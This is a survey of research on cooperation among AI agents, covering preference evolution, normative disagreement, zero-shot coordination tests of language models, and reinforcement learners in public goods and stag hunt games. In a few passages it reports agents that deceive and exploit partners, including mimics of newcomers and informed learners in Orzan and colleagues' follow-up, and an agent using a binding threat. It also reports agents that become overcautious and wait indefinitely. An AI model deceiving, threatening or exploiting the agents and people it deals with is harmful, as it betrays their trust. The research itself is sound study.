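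The prisoner's dilemma is an even clearer case. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If everyone defects, newcomers who cooperate only when they recognize each other gain exactly p, the probability of recognition, so mutual defection is unstable whenever p is positive. Mutual cooperation is also unstable when p is small, because a defector usually goes unrecognized and gets 3. So when p is small but positive, the game has no stable outcome in which everyone plays one definite action.

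These results assume that agents who see a partner's preferences see them correctly. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) allows for misleading signals and shows that if a signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often agents receive it.

Recognition mistakes do the most damage while newcomers are rare. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population in the running stag hunt example and always recognize each other, but sometimes mistake an incumbent for a newcomer. Each such mistake lowers a newcomer's payoff by 2. Newcomers meet 99 incumbents for every fellow newcomer, so a false-alarm rate just above 1% eliminates their advantage.

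Another weak point is the requirement that incumbents withstand every possible equilibrium. Two newcomers who recognize each other are still playing a stag hunt, and might both hunt hare. *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences* (Norman, 2012) instead assumes a mechanism that picks one equilibrium for any pair of preferences. Stable outcomes are efficient under certain mechanisms, but if the mechanism is left unspecified, it is no longer clear that they must be. Norman uses global games as an illustration.

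In the running stag hunt, for example, suppose preferences are fully visible and each pair plays the equilibrium that is risk-dominant under the two agents' own preferences. Newcomers enjoy hunting stag, which is worth an extra b to them whatever their partner does. Two newcomers each lose 1 + b by leaving stag/stag and 2 − b by leaving hare/hare, so they hunt stag if b is above 1/2. When a newcomer meets an ordinary agent, the products of their losses are 1 + b for stag and 2(2 − b) for hare, so they hunt hare if b is below 1. A taste for stag worth 0.75 therefore produces the secret handshake without agents having to agree on what the badge means, while a taste worth 0.25 is too weak to change what any pair plays.

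### Partners from separate populations

Tu and Juang extend the model to agents from separate populations, each with its own role, such as buyers who deal only with sellers. Newcomers can enter several populations at once, and they fail if they earn less than the incumbents in at least one. Once the newcomers in that population die out, those in the other populations lose the partners on whom their advantage depended.

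This can keep a bad convention in place even when visibility is nearly perfect. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, both agents earn nothing if their actions differ and 5 each if both choose their first action. If both choose their second, the first agent still earns 5 but the second earns 10.

The first convention is stable at every p below 1 but unstable at p = 1, where newcomers can move to the second action without lowering anyone's payoff. At p = 0.99, two newcomers who use the second action when they recognize each other mismatch about 2% of the time. The newcomer in the first role then averages 4.90 instead of 5, with no gain to offset the loss, while its partner averages 9.80. The first convention therefore survives even though its replacement is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

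In the stag hunt both sides gain from the switch, so this protection doesn't apply. Tu and Juang prove that when p is close to 1, no convention in which everyone plays without randomizing is stable if another outcome is strictly better for everyone.

With three populations, even a good convention can fail under perfect visibility. Tu and Juang construct a game in which two newcomers can deviate together without reducing their own payoffs, while the third agent loses 7 whatever it does. When three newcomers meet, they return to the original actions, so only incumbents suffer this loss. The incumbents therefore fall behind, even though the newcomers earn no more than they would under the original convention. Since that convention is the only candidate for stability, the game has no stable outcome.

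A convention is safe from such attacks at every level of observability if every group that deviates from it lowers its own total payoff. Hunting stag meets this condition when the hunt needs every hunter, because each deserter gives up the best payoff and leaves the rest of its group without a stag.

### Mimics and deception

An agent could imitate a newcomer's badge, leading real newcomers to hunt stag while it hunts hare. Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, and Heller and Mohlin quote a later statement of it by Robson and Samuelson: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible."

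In the running stag hunt, a mimic earns 3 from a newcomer that recognizes its badge and 2 from one that doesn't, so at visibility p it averages 2 + p. A genuine newcomer averages 2 + 3p² − p from another newcomer, which is more than the mimic earns only if p is above 2/3, the game's belief threshold. At p = 0.8 the genuine newcomer earns 3.12 and the mimic 2.80, but at p = 0.5 they earn 2.25 and 2.50. Visibility between 1/3 and 2/3 is enough for newcomers to overtake the old hare hunters but not to stay ahead of mimics. If newcomers reached two-thirds of the population before mimics appeared, they could hunt stag even with partners they didn't recognize. A mimic would then earn 3 from a newcomer, less than the 4 newcomers earn from each other.

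In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Each agent has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. When agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. It then sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If deception fails, or the agents have the same level, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

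The main result is that in most games, including the running stag hunt, an efficient outcome is stable only if the deviation gain is no larger than the effective cost of deception. The deviation gain is the most that an agent could earn by departing from the efficient action while its partner sticks to it. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of fooling an agent of the lowest level.

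An agent that fools a stag hunter and hunts hare gets 3 instead of 4, so the deviation gain at stag/stag is zero. The stag convention is stable even if deception always works and barely lowers the deceiver's payoff. In Tu and Juang's prisoner's dilemma, the deviation gain is 1. If a higher level lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and deceives half the time, the agent loses 0.6 per successful deception, which is less than the gain, so cooperation is unstable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which sophisticated agents exploit the rest.

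Easy deception doesn't protect the hare convention, because equally sophisticated agents always recognize each other. Newcomers at the highest level can therefore still use the secret handshake. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge how much depends on this assumption. When they relax it so that undeceived agents recognize each other only with probability p, they obtain a somewhat weaker form of efficiency. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then becomes unstable at any p below 1, however difficult deception is.

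### Choosing partners by their objectives

Random matching forces newcomers to spend most of their time with incumbents. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) instead lets agents choose their partners. A set of partnerships is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium, possibly using a shared randomizing device, and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners and play some other equilibrium together.

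If agents can see each other's objectives, this definition rules out the hare convention even among ordinary selfish agents, because any two hare hunters could pair up, agree on stag and earn 4 each. However, the definition assumes that two agents who would gain from coordinating will find each other and coordinate, so it is open to van Damme and Carlsson's objection to assuming collective rationality.

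The model is more informative about games in which selfish agents cannot sustain the best outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who care only about the pair's total payoff can sustain it, but they may accept a poor share and fall behind. Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preferences that, when visible, always earn at least as much as any competitor, whatever their share of the population:

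- A morally constrained selfish agent cares about its own payoff, but only when the pair achieves the highest possible total. Any other outcome is worth nothing to it.
- A parochial efficient agent cares about the pair's total payoff, but only when its partner has the same preferences. Any other partnership is worth nothing to it.

When preferences are hidden, agents see only public labels and know how common each preference is under each label. A morally constrained agent may then stay in a bad partnership, because a stranger who accepts its proposal might have different preferences and act differently. A parochial agent has nothing to lose by leaving a partner of another kind. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents still do at least as well as any competitor. Dekel and colleagues, by contrast, found that hidden preferences allow any strict equilibrium to last. The results differ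 because, when agents can choose partners, the way they sort themselves makes the labels informative.

### If developers did the selecting

Heller and Mohlin interpret selection as either biological inheritance or imitation, in which a newcomer to the population copies an existing member with probability proportional to that member's success. Developers who copy the objectives of successful AI agents would fit the imitation interpretation, but this is an inference from the theory and holds only under several conditions.

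Developers would have to choose objectives by what agents earn, and change them slowly enough for behavior to settle between changes. They would also have to detect small differences in earnings. If newcomers are 1% of the population and recognize each other perfectly, they average 2.02 in the running stag hunt example, while the incumbents average 2. A developer comparing a few weeks of noisy results could easily miss that difference.

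The secret handshake is possible only if the range of possible preferences is wide enough for unusual objectives to appear. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this point about models that restrict the range. If every developer trains its agents toward the same few goals, the newcomers who could end a hare convention may never appear.

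The agents would need hard-to-fake evidence of each other's objectives. A statement of purpose that any agent can copy would not distinguish genuine partners from mimics. Evidence of who built an agent might be more reliable, but it would reveal the agent's objective only if the developer gave all its agents the same one.

The assumption of many small groups meeting at random is probably the least realistic. A single company might run a large share of the agents in a market and change their objectives together. A company that ran more than half of the agents in the stag hunt would gain by making them all hunt stag, even if no agent could recognize any other. With a share of 60%, its agents would average 2.4 instead of 2. Its competitors' hare hunters would average 2.6, though, so developers who copied the most successful agents would copy the competitors. They would copy the company's agents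 only if its share were above two-thirds.

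## Agents built on different assumptions about each other

Developers determine an agent's objective and also, on purpose or by accident, what it assumes about the agents it will meet, including how many are competitive, what counts as a fair deal, and what an ambiguous signal means. Two agents can each reason well from their own assumptions and still fail to coordinate because those assumptions don't match.

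*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that separately train negotiating agents and deploy them without agreeing on how the agents should behave. Most complex interactions have many equilibria. Each company can train its agent to play its part in a good equilibrium, but the other company's agent may be playing a different one. A company therefore can't tell how well its agent will coordinate with the other company's agent by testing it alone or against copies of itself.

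### Priors that don't match

A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before it sees any evidence. Game theorists usually assume that players share a prior about each other's private information, such as their objectives. Separately built agents have no reason to satisfy this assumption. Many different priors about strangers are reasonable, and evidence may not make the agents' beliefs converge, because an agent may meet a partner only once and a record of past actions often fits several objectives.

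In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting stag is the better choice only if an agent is more than 2/3 sure that its partner will do the same. Some partners are competitive and always hunt hare. One company's designers think 10% of agents are competitive, and another's think 40% are. The first company's agent assumes that all ordinary agents share its estimate and will hunt stag, so it expects 3.6 from stag and 2.9 from hare, and it hunts stag. The second company's agent is at most 60% sure that its partner will hunt stag, so it hunts hare. The first agent gets 0 and the second gets 3, although neither is competitive. If both had used the 10% figure, they could have had 4 each.

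Threats can make the loss worse. Suppose an agent demands a payment of 10 and threatens to wreck a joint venture if it isn't paid. Wrecking the venture would cost the target 50 and hurt the threatening agent too. The target can't tell whether the agent has bound itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing. Refusing a bluffer costs nothing, so the target should pay only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be binding. The threatening agent can work this out, and it will bind itself only if it expects the target to pay.

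If both agents know that the target's estimate is 40%, the target pays. If both know that it is 10%, the threatening agent doesn't bind itself. But if the target's estimate is 10% and the threatening agent believes it is 40%, the threatening agent binds itself, the target refuses, and both get the worst outcome. In this model, agents with a common prior never reach that outcome.

### Fair by different standards

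Agents that know each other's payoffs exactly can still disagree about which outcome to aim for. Stastny and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

| | Partner picks Bach | Partner picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents go to the Bach concert, their payoffs total 5, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. If both go to Stravinsky, the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. If they let a coin flip that both can see decide, they average 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, a standard that goes back to John Nash. Each solution follows a respectable principle, but an agent that maximizes the total and an agent that favors the worse-off will go to different concerts, and both will get 0 every time they play.

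Generosity doesn't prevent miscoordination. Suppose the agent that would get 4 from Bach picks Stravinsky for its partner's sake, while the partner picks Bach because it gives the higher total payoff. Both agents give up the concert they prefer, and both get 0.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. It also shouldn't arise if the payoffs are 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, because tossing a fair coin is then the best choice by every impartial standard.

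One study tested two learning methods in four games. The first, a version of tit-for-tat, learns one policy that maximizes a chosen standard of fairness and another that punishes partners who deviate. The second, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's behavior affects what its partner learns, and has no built-in standard. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game with coins, independently trained agents typically cooperated. In two bargaining games, independently trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the bargaining game about choosing a concert, separate LOLA runs settled on different concerts, so this kind of disagreement can also arise without anyone giving the agents different standards.

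The other bargaining game takes place on a grid. The agents must work together to collect some coins, which are worth more to one agent than to the other. Other coins belong to a single agent. An agent that cares about equality thinks the agent that gains less from the shared coins should take some of its own coins as compensation. A tit-for-tat agent that wants the highest total may treat this as cheating and punish it.

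On a scale from 0 (complete breakdown) to 1 (the best possible result under either standard), two total-maximizing agents scored 0.82. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent held which standard, probably because there is nothing to punish when the agent with the smaller share is the one that doesn't ask for compensation.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept more than one standard. When such an agent notices its partner following a different standard that it also accepts, it draws again from its own list instead of punishing the partner. Making the equality-minded agent flexible raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

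However, a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on. A developer whose agent prefers Bach gains 2 by making it insist on Bach, as long as the other developer's agent is flexible. If both developers make their agents insist on their own favorites, both agents get 0, so the developers are themselves playing the concert game. Stastny and colleagues show that this tradeoff is hard to avoid. If each agent insists on its favorite concert as part of an equilibrium, neither can do better than it would by giving in, which limits them to 2 and 1. A strategy that did better against stubborn partners would no longer be an equilibrium strategy, and other agents could exploit it.

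### The cat-and-dog game

Zero-shot coordination with a stranger is difficult even when the agents' interests are identical. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced a small game in 2021 that isolates the problem. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. They share all rewards. Alice can:

- end the game for a reward of 1;
- turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free;
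- remove the wall, which costs 5.

Bob can then take a reward of 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

If Alice and Bob train together, they may learn that a lit bulb means a cat and earn 10 every time. Another pair may learn that it means a dog and do equally well, so neither pair's training rewards would reveal that their conventions conflict. If the first Alice then meets the second Bob, they lose 10 every time.

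Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, using the light is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Removing the wall is worth 5, because Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so Alice should use the light only if p is at least 75%. If Bob is a stranger and there is no reason to favor either convention, p is 50%, and the light is worth 0 if he guesses and 0.5 if he doesn't.

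The wall is a safe choice because it works whatever Bob believes about lights. Two agents who hunt hare give up a better outcome that both could identify. Alice and a stranger also give up a better outcome, but there are two ways to reach it and neither can know which the other would try, so taking the 5 is the best they can do.

Hu and colleagues' training method, off-belief learning, leads agents to this choice. Each agent acts as if its partner's earlier moves had been random, and expects its partner to treat its own moves the same way. A light switched at random carries no information about the animal, so Bob would take the 0.5. Removing the wall reveals the animal even if Alice does it at random. Alice therefore compares 0.5 for the light, 1 for ending the game and 5 for the wall.

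### Language models that meet strangers

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) reports how language models handle the cat-and-dog game and other small coordination problems. The models had the rules, the payoffs and instructions to aim to score well with independent partners, but no information about which convention a partner would use.

In one set of tests, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs that could play either role. The table gives average scores for self-play, in which one program plays both roles, and for cross-play, in which two separately written programs play each other.

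| Game | Score from always playing safe | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signaling game | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Card game with two equally good conventions | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow tunnel | none | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In the cat-and-dog game, programs from different models did worse than if Alice had ended the game for a reward of 1. Playing ten rounds didn't solve the problem either, although the agents could have played safe at first and used what they learned to agree on a convention. In the tunnel, two agents must swap ends, one has to give way, and every step carries a penalty of 1.

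The programs did well in the card game because its labels suggested a convention. The cards were numbered 1 and 2, the useful actions were labeled A and C, and the models paired them in order. Pairing in order failed with the animals. Many programs put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Alphabetical order wouldn't be reliable even if every model used it, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

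Models that chose their moves directly, without writing a program, made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and recognized that neither convention was inherently preferable. It used the light anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that a lit bulb was a warning and guessed dog.

More capable models didn't reliably perform better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall more than 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.2 and at most 11% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's rate from 0% to 74% but lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that the smaller models were more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would share when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself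 worsened the results.

Hayler and colleagues also tried giving every agent the same short instructions, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. An agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one it could replace with an equivalent convention. In a small test with four models choosing their moves directly, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 without the instructions, and every pair scored 5 with them. Worked examples from other games raised the average to 4.8, but some pairs still lost 10 in some games.

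The instructions can also make agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, they raised the cross-play score between different models' programs from 25.5 to 36.2, but self-play fell from 96.3 to 63.1 because agents kept playing safe when they could have formed a convention. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it, so one of them, no matter which, has to let the other go first. With the instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed 30% of the time, up from 14%, often because each waited for the other.

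### What stands out to whom

People often coordinate without an explicit convention by choosing whatever stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to pick the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same things stand out to language models. They gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

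When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people used cultural cues and the models tended to favor options that seemed central.

More reasoning didn't help. The open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then picked the first option on its list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options separately for each agent, and each agent saw only its own list, so an option's position couldn't help two agents coordinate.

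Asking the models to choose the option that would stand out most to humans had little effect on their agreement, but asking for the most culturally relevant option raised it to the human level or above. The second prompt works only if the developers of the different models all use it, and "culturally relevant" may mean something else to people outside the two groups that supplied the human answers.

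The models did better in a bargaining game that combined shared and competing interests. Two players each assign the disks on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with recorded human choices. GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both averaged 28.5, but their human partners averaged 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The larger model left fewer disks in dispute, which raised its partners' average without lowering its own. More reasoning again made no difference.

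### Thinking the same number of steps ahead

Sometimes agents need to do different things to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues mention a video from 2024 of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but it fails when both cars do it.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this with a game in which two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds. Each earns 5 when their choices differ and nothing when they match, so each can earn at most 75. Each agent sees the other's last choice but not how the other reasons. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but Mu and colleagues varied how many steps each one thought ahead about its partner. The table shows what an agent does after a round in which their choices match.

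| Steps of reasoning about the partner | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat its last choice | Switch |
| 1 | Switch | Stay |
| 2 | Stay | Switch |

An agent that switches does well with one that stays, so pairs whose reasoning differed by exactly one step earned the full 75. All other pairs earned 0 because both agents kept switching or both kept staying. An agent that thinks two steps ahead acts like one that doesn't think about its partner at all, so adding a second step helps with some partners and hurts with others. When agents instead saw how often their partner had chosen each option, mismatched pairs earned between 0 and 22.

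Mismatched pairs also did badly at moving past each other on a small grid. In the narrower of two layouts, pairs one step apart finished in seven or eight moves, while the others nearly always reached the 30-move limit without finishing. The effect was weaker when there were more ways to succeed. With three options in the choice game and more randomness in the model's answers, mismatched pairs earned 35 to 66, while the supposedly compatible pairs earned 46.5 to 74.

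Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that tracks which level of reasoning best predicts its partner's choices and responds accordingly. It earned at least 70 with every partner that reasoned at a fixed level. But two of these agents earned 0 together when both always used the predictor that had worked best so far, because they kept adapting in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the predictors partly at random averaged 68 with a copy of itself, which suggests that some randomness can let one of two identical agents go first.

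### Giving strangers something in common

If developers can talk before deployment, they can settle some of these matters directly. For example, they could agree on a standard of fairness for high-stakes disputes, or on a formula for turning evidence that both agents can see into a shared prior. Averaging the agents' own reported estimates would be less reliable because an agent may gain by misreporting. In the threat example, the target would gain by reporting a lower probability that the threat is binding than it actually believes.

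An agent joining an established group can instead learn how its members already coordinate. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that joins a hospital's surgeons. An experienced and an inexperienced surgeon each get a reward of 7 if both work cautiously, and 6 if both work at a moderate pace. If one works fast and the other cautiously, they each get 3. The assistant doesn't know its partner's experience or preferences, so it can't tell in advance which pace will suit them.

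Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make two assumptions about the group. The first is that each member, whoever its partner is, does nearly as well as it could have done by repeating any one action. The second is that when two members meet, they do about as well as they would in some equilibrium, where no other equilibrium is better for both. They prove that these assumptions are not enough for a newcomer to cooperate reliably. For instance, members might use their first few operations to show each other how experienced they are, as in the secret handshake between agents with visible preferences. A newcomer that doesn't know the routine could send the wrong message or look like an impostor.

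The newcomer therefore needs records of members working with each other. Copying their behavior over a whole series of operations would take too much data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the series. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead have the newcomer imitate a member only until it learns what kind of partner it has, then commit to a strategy that suits that partner. They prove that this can require much less data.

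The method requires a group that already coordinates well, and it assumes that the newcomer cares more about helping its partner than about maximizing its own payoff. It suits an assistant joining a surgical team better than two new trading agents from rival companies, which have no shared group to learn from.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied a remedy for agents that can share private information but have reason to fear doing so. Suppose a buyer has an urgent deadline. If it proves this to its partner, they can arrange a suitable shipment, but the partner could also use the information to demand a larger share of the savings. The buyer may therefore keep quiet and miss the shipment. With a conditional commitment, it would disclose the deadline only to a partner whose program is bound to divide the savings acceptably. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions,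 such commitments let agents reach outcomes that are efficient given everything they jointly know, including in some cases where unconditional disclosure would fail.

The agents must be able to check each other's commitments, which is easier for programs that can read each other's code than for people or companies. They also need a way to prove what they disclose, or a buyer could invent a deadline. Many divisions of the savings can be equilibria. If one company's program will disclose only to partners that split the savings equally, and the other's only to partners that split them in proportion to order size, neither will disclose anything.

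## Reinforcement learners that see incentives through noise

A reinforcement learner can start without any assumptions about its partner. It tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward, so its behavior depends on what it can observe while it learns. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studied learners that cannot clearly observe whether cooperation earns more reward.

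They trained ten learners on a public goods game. Two learners at a time, picked at random, play 200 rounds together. In each round, both have 4 coins and either keep them or contribute them to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number f and divides it equally, so a contribution of 4 coins returns 2f coins to each player. The value of f determines how well the learners' interests align:

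- Below 1, contributing shrinks the pair's total.
- Between 1 and 2, contributing raises the total but costs the contributor more than it gets back, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 2, contributing pays for itself.

During training, f ranges from 0.5 to 3.5 and stays the same while a pair plays. Each round, each learner sees f plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and a reading below zero counts as zero. In the basic version, a learner bases its choice on this reading alone. The table shows how often the learners contributed, averaged over 20 runs.

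| f | No noise | Noise | Benchmark with noise | Noise, reputation | Noise, reputation, half norm-followers | Noise, self-play rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 23% | 22% | 34% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 31% | 25% | 57% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 40% | 33% | 64% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 77% | 65% | 83% | 78% |

At f = 3.5, where contributing is best for everyone, noise cut contributions from 98% to 40%. Average earnings fell from about 13.8 to 8 coins per round.

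### How much of the drop is due to the noise?

The benchmark column is a separate calculation, not taken from Orzan and colleagues. It describes a memoryless agent that maximizes its own expected payoff. Since f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5, a range with midpoint 2, the agent should expect f to be above 2 exactly when its reading is. It therefore contributes whenever its reading is above 2, which happens 77% of the time at f = 3.5 and 40% at f = 1.5.

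By this standard, only 21 points of the 58-point drop at f = 3.5 are unavoidable given the noise. The rest comes from the learners being too cautious. They contributed about as often as agents that wait for a reading of 4.

The drop at f = 1.5 needs a different explanation, because a selfish learner that knows f is 1.5 should never contribute. Noise should have raised its contributions from 0% to 40%, but they fell from 78% to 16%. The 78% rate without noise is the unexpected result. Simpler learners, which stored a separate value for each f in a table, did stop contributing at f = 1.5 when there was no noise. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may have carried over behavior they learned at higher values of f, which made up half of the training range.

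Memory would also have helped. A learner that averaged its readings would soon have known f almost exactly, since the average of 200 independent readings has an error of only about 0.14.

Contributing changes a learner's own payoff by 2f − 4 coins whatever its partner does, so the game has no belief threshold. The shortfall at f = 3.5 arises because both learners misjudge the payoffs. Greater confidence in each other would not correct this mistake, so the shortfall is not a coordination failure in the strict sense.

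### Reputation, norm-followers and self-play rewards

Orzan and colleagues tried several ways to restore cooperation. In one, each learner has a good or bad reputation that its partner can see. A learner earns a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation is good or by keeping its coins when its partner's reputation is bad. Reputations don't change when f is below 1. Adding reputations raised contributions at f = 3.5 from 40% to 65%, but it requires a record-keeper that can tell whether f is really below 1, which the learners cannot.

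Adding agents that always follow the norm had a larger effect. These agents contribute if they read f as at least 1 and their partner has a good reputation. When they made up half the population, contributions reached 83% at f = 3.5, but also 34% at f = 0.5, where a contributor's 4 coins become 1 coin for each player and only the partner gains. When they made up 90%, contributions reached 98% at f = 1.0, where a contributor loses 2 coins and the pair gains nothing overall.

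With self-play rewards, nine-tenths of a learner's reward is the payoff it would get against a copy of itself if its reading of f were correct. Two copies earn 4f each if both contribute and 4 each if both keep their coins, so this reward lowers the threshold for contributing from a reading of 2 to about 1. That should make a payoff-maximizer contribute too often. These learners were overcautious, so the lower threshold roughly offset their excess caution, and their contributions came close to the benchmark at every value of f.

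Combining the methods reduced some of the unwanted cooperation. With reputations, self-play rewards and half the population following the norm, contributions were 91% at f = 3.5 and 15% at f = 0.5.

A follow-up, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), let learners develop their own signals. Communication could increase cooperation when all the learners were equally uncertain about f. When only some knew f, the informed ones learned to deceive and exploit the others. This may be because a partner's contribution in the original game is worth 2f coins to an agent whatever the agent itself does, so an informed agent always benefits if its partner believes that f is high. Aumann's objection to promises in the stag hunt also applies to such claims about the payoffs.

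### Learners in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, the best action depends on the partner. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let learners transfer rewards to each other. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, studied learners that see only their own noisy payoffs. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained learners to be wary of their partners. All three papers describe the safe action as risk-dominant, but the payoffs in only two of them support this.

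| Study | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare beside stag | Both hunt hare | Belief threshold | Is hare risk-dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | −2, −6 or −10 | 1 | 1 | 75%, 88% or 92% | Yes |
| Chasparis | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 60% | Yes |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | No, it ties with stag |

In the third game, stag and hare both average 2 against a partner equally likely to choose either, but hare has the higher guaranteed payoff.

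Wang and colleagues let a learner add a gift to either action. The gift moves a fixed amount from the learner's own reward to its partner's. Giving always lowers the giver's reward, so the learners eventually stop. Wang and colleagues prove that if the game is played once, gifts add no equilibria in which players choose without randomizing. Even so, learners that could give gifts ended up hunting together more often than learners that couldn't.

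Their explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky. But in the one-shot game, a gift arrives whatever the recipient does, so unlike an insurance payment that goes only to lone stag hunters, it cannot change which action is better for the recipient. The benefit must come from the learning process. One possibility is that early gifts lower the giver's average reward. Hunting without a gift can then look better than average, and so become more likely, even while foraging would be better still.

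Noise in the payoffs did not change which convention prevailed in Chasparis's stag hunt. Each learner keeps a probability for each action and occasionally acts at random. It cannot see its partner's actions or the payoff table. Under the standard rule, a payoff raises the probability of the action that earned it, in proportion to the payoff's size. Pairs using this rule settled on hare with or without noise. The stag convention is easier to leave than the hare convention because payoffs affect how fast a new habit forms. A learner who tries hare beside a stag hunter earns 3, while one who tries stag beside a hare hunter earns only 1.

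Chasparis's alternative gives each learner an aspiration level, a slowly changing average of its recent payoffs. A payoff below this level barely reinforces the action that earned it. The two conventions are now about equally hard for one learner to leave by itself, because doing so always lowers its payoff. If a mismatch takes hold, it can end with the hare hunter switching to stag for a payoff of 5, or with the stag hunter switching to hare for 4. The larger payoff reinforces the new action more, so stag is stochastically stable. Chasparis proves that this holds whether or not hare is risk-dominant. The two rules reach opposite conventions in the same game, which supports Bergin and Lipman's view that predictions require a model of why agents depart from a convention.

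Noise matters less here than in global games because these learners do not reason about what their partner has seen. But they learn slowly. In simulations, the share of rounds in which both learners hunted stag rose toward 100% only as the runs got longer. Smaller learning steps make the outcome steadier, but Chasparis warns that the wait could be too long for engineering systems.

### Training agents to be wary of their partners

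Learners that train together often come to rely on each other's habits, which makes zero-shot coordination with strangers harder. Strategic risk aversion is one proposed remedy. An agent values each action as if its partner might behave worse than expected, with a penalty that keeps this imagined partner close to the real one. A common version replaces the average payoff with

−(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−a × payoff)),

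where a is the strength of the aversion. As a approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average.

In the stag hunt that Gonzales and colleagues used, hunting hare always yields a reward of 2. Under this formula, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts stag with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−2a)). This threshold is 50% without risk aversion, 73% when a is 0.5 and 88% when a is 1. Risk aversion therefore leads an agent that would otherwise be indifferent at 50% to choose hare.

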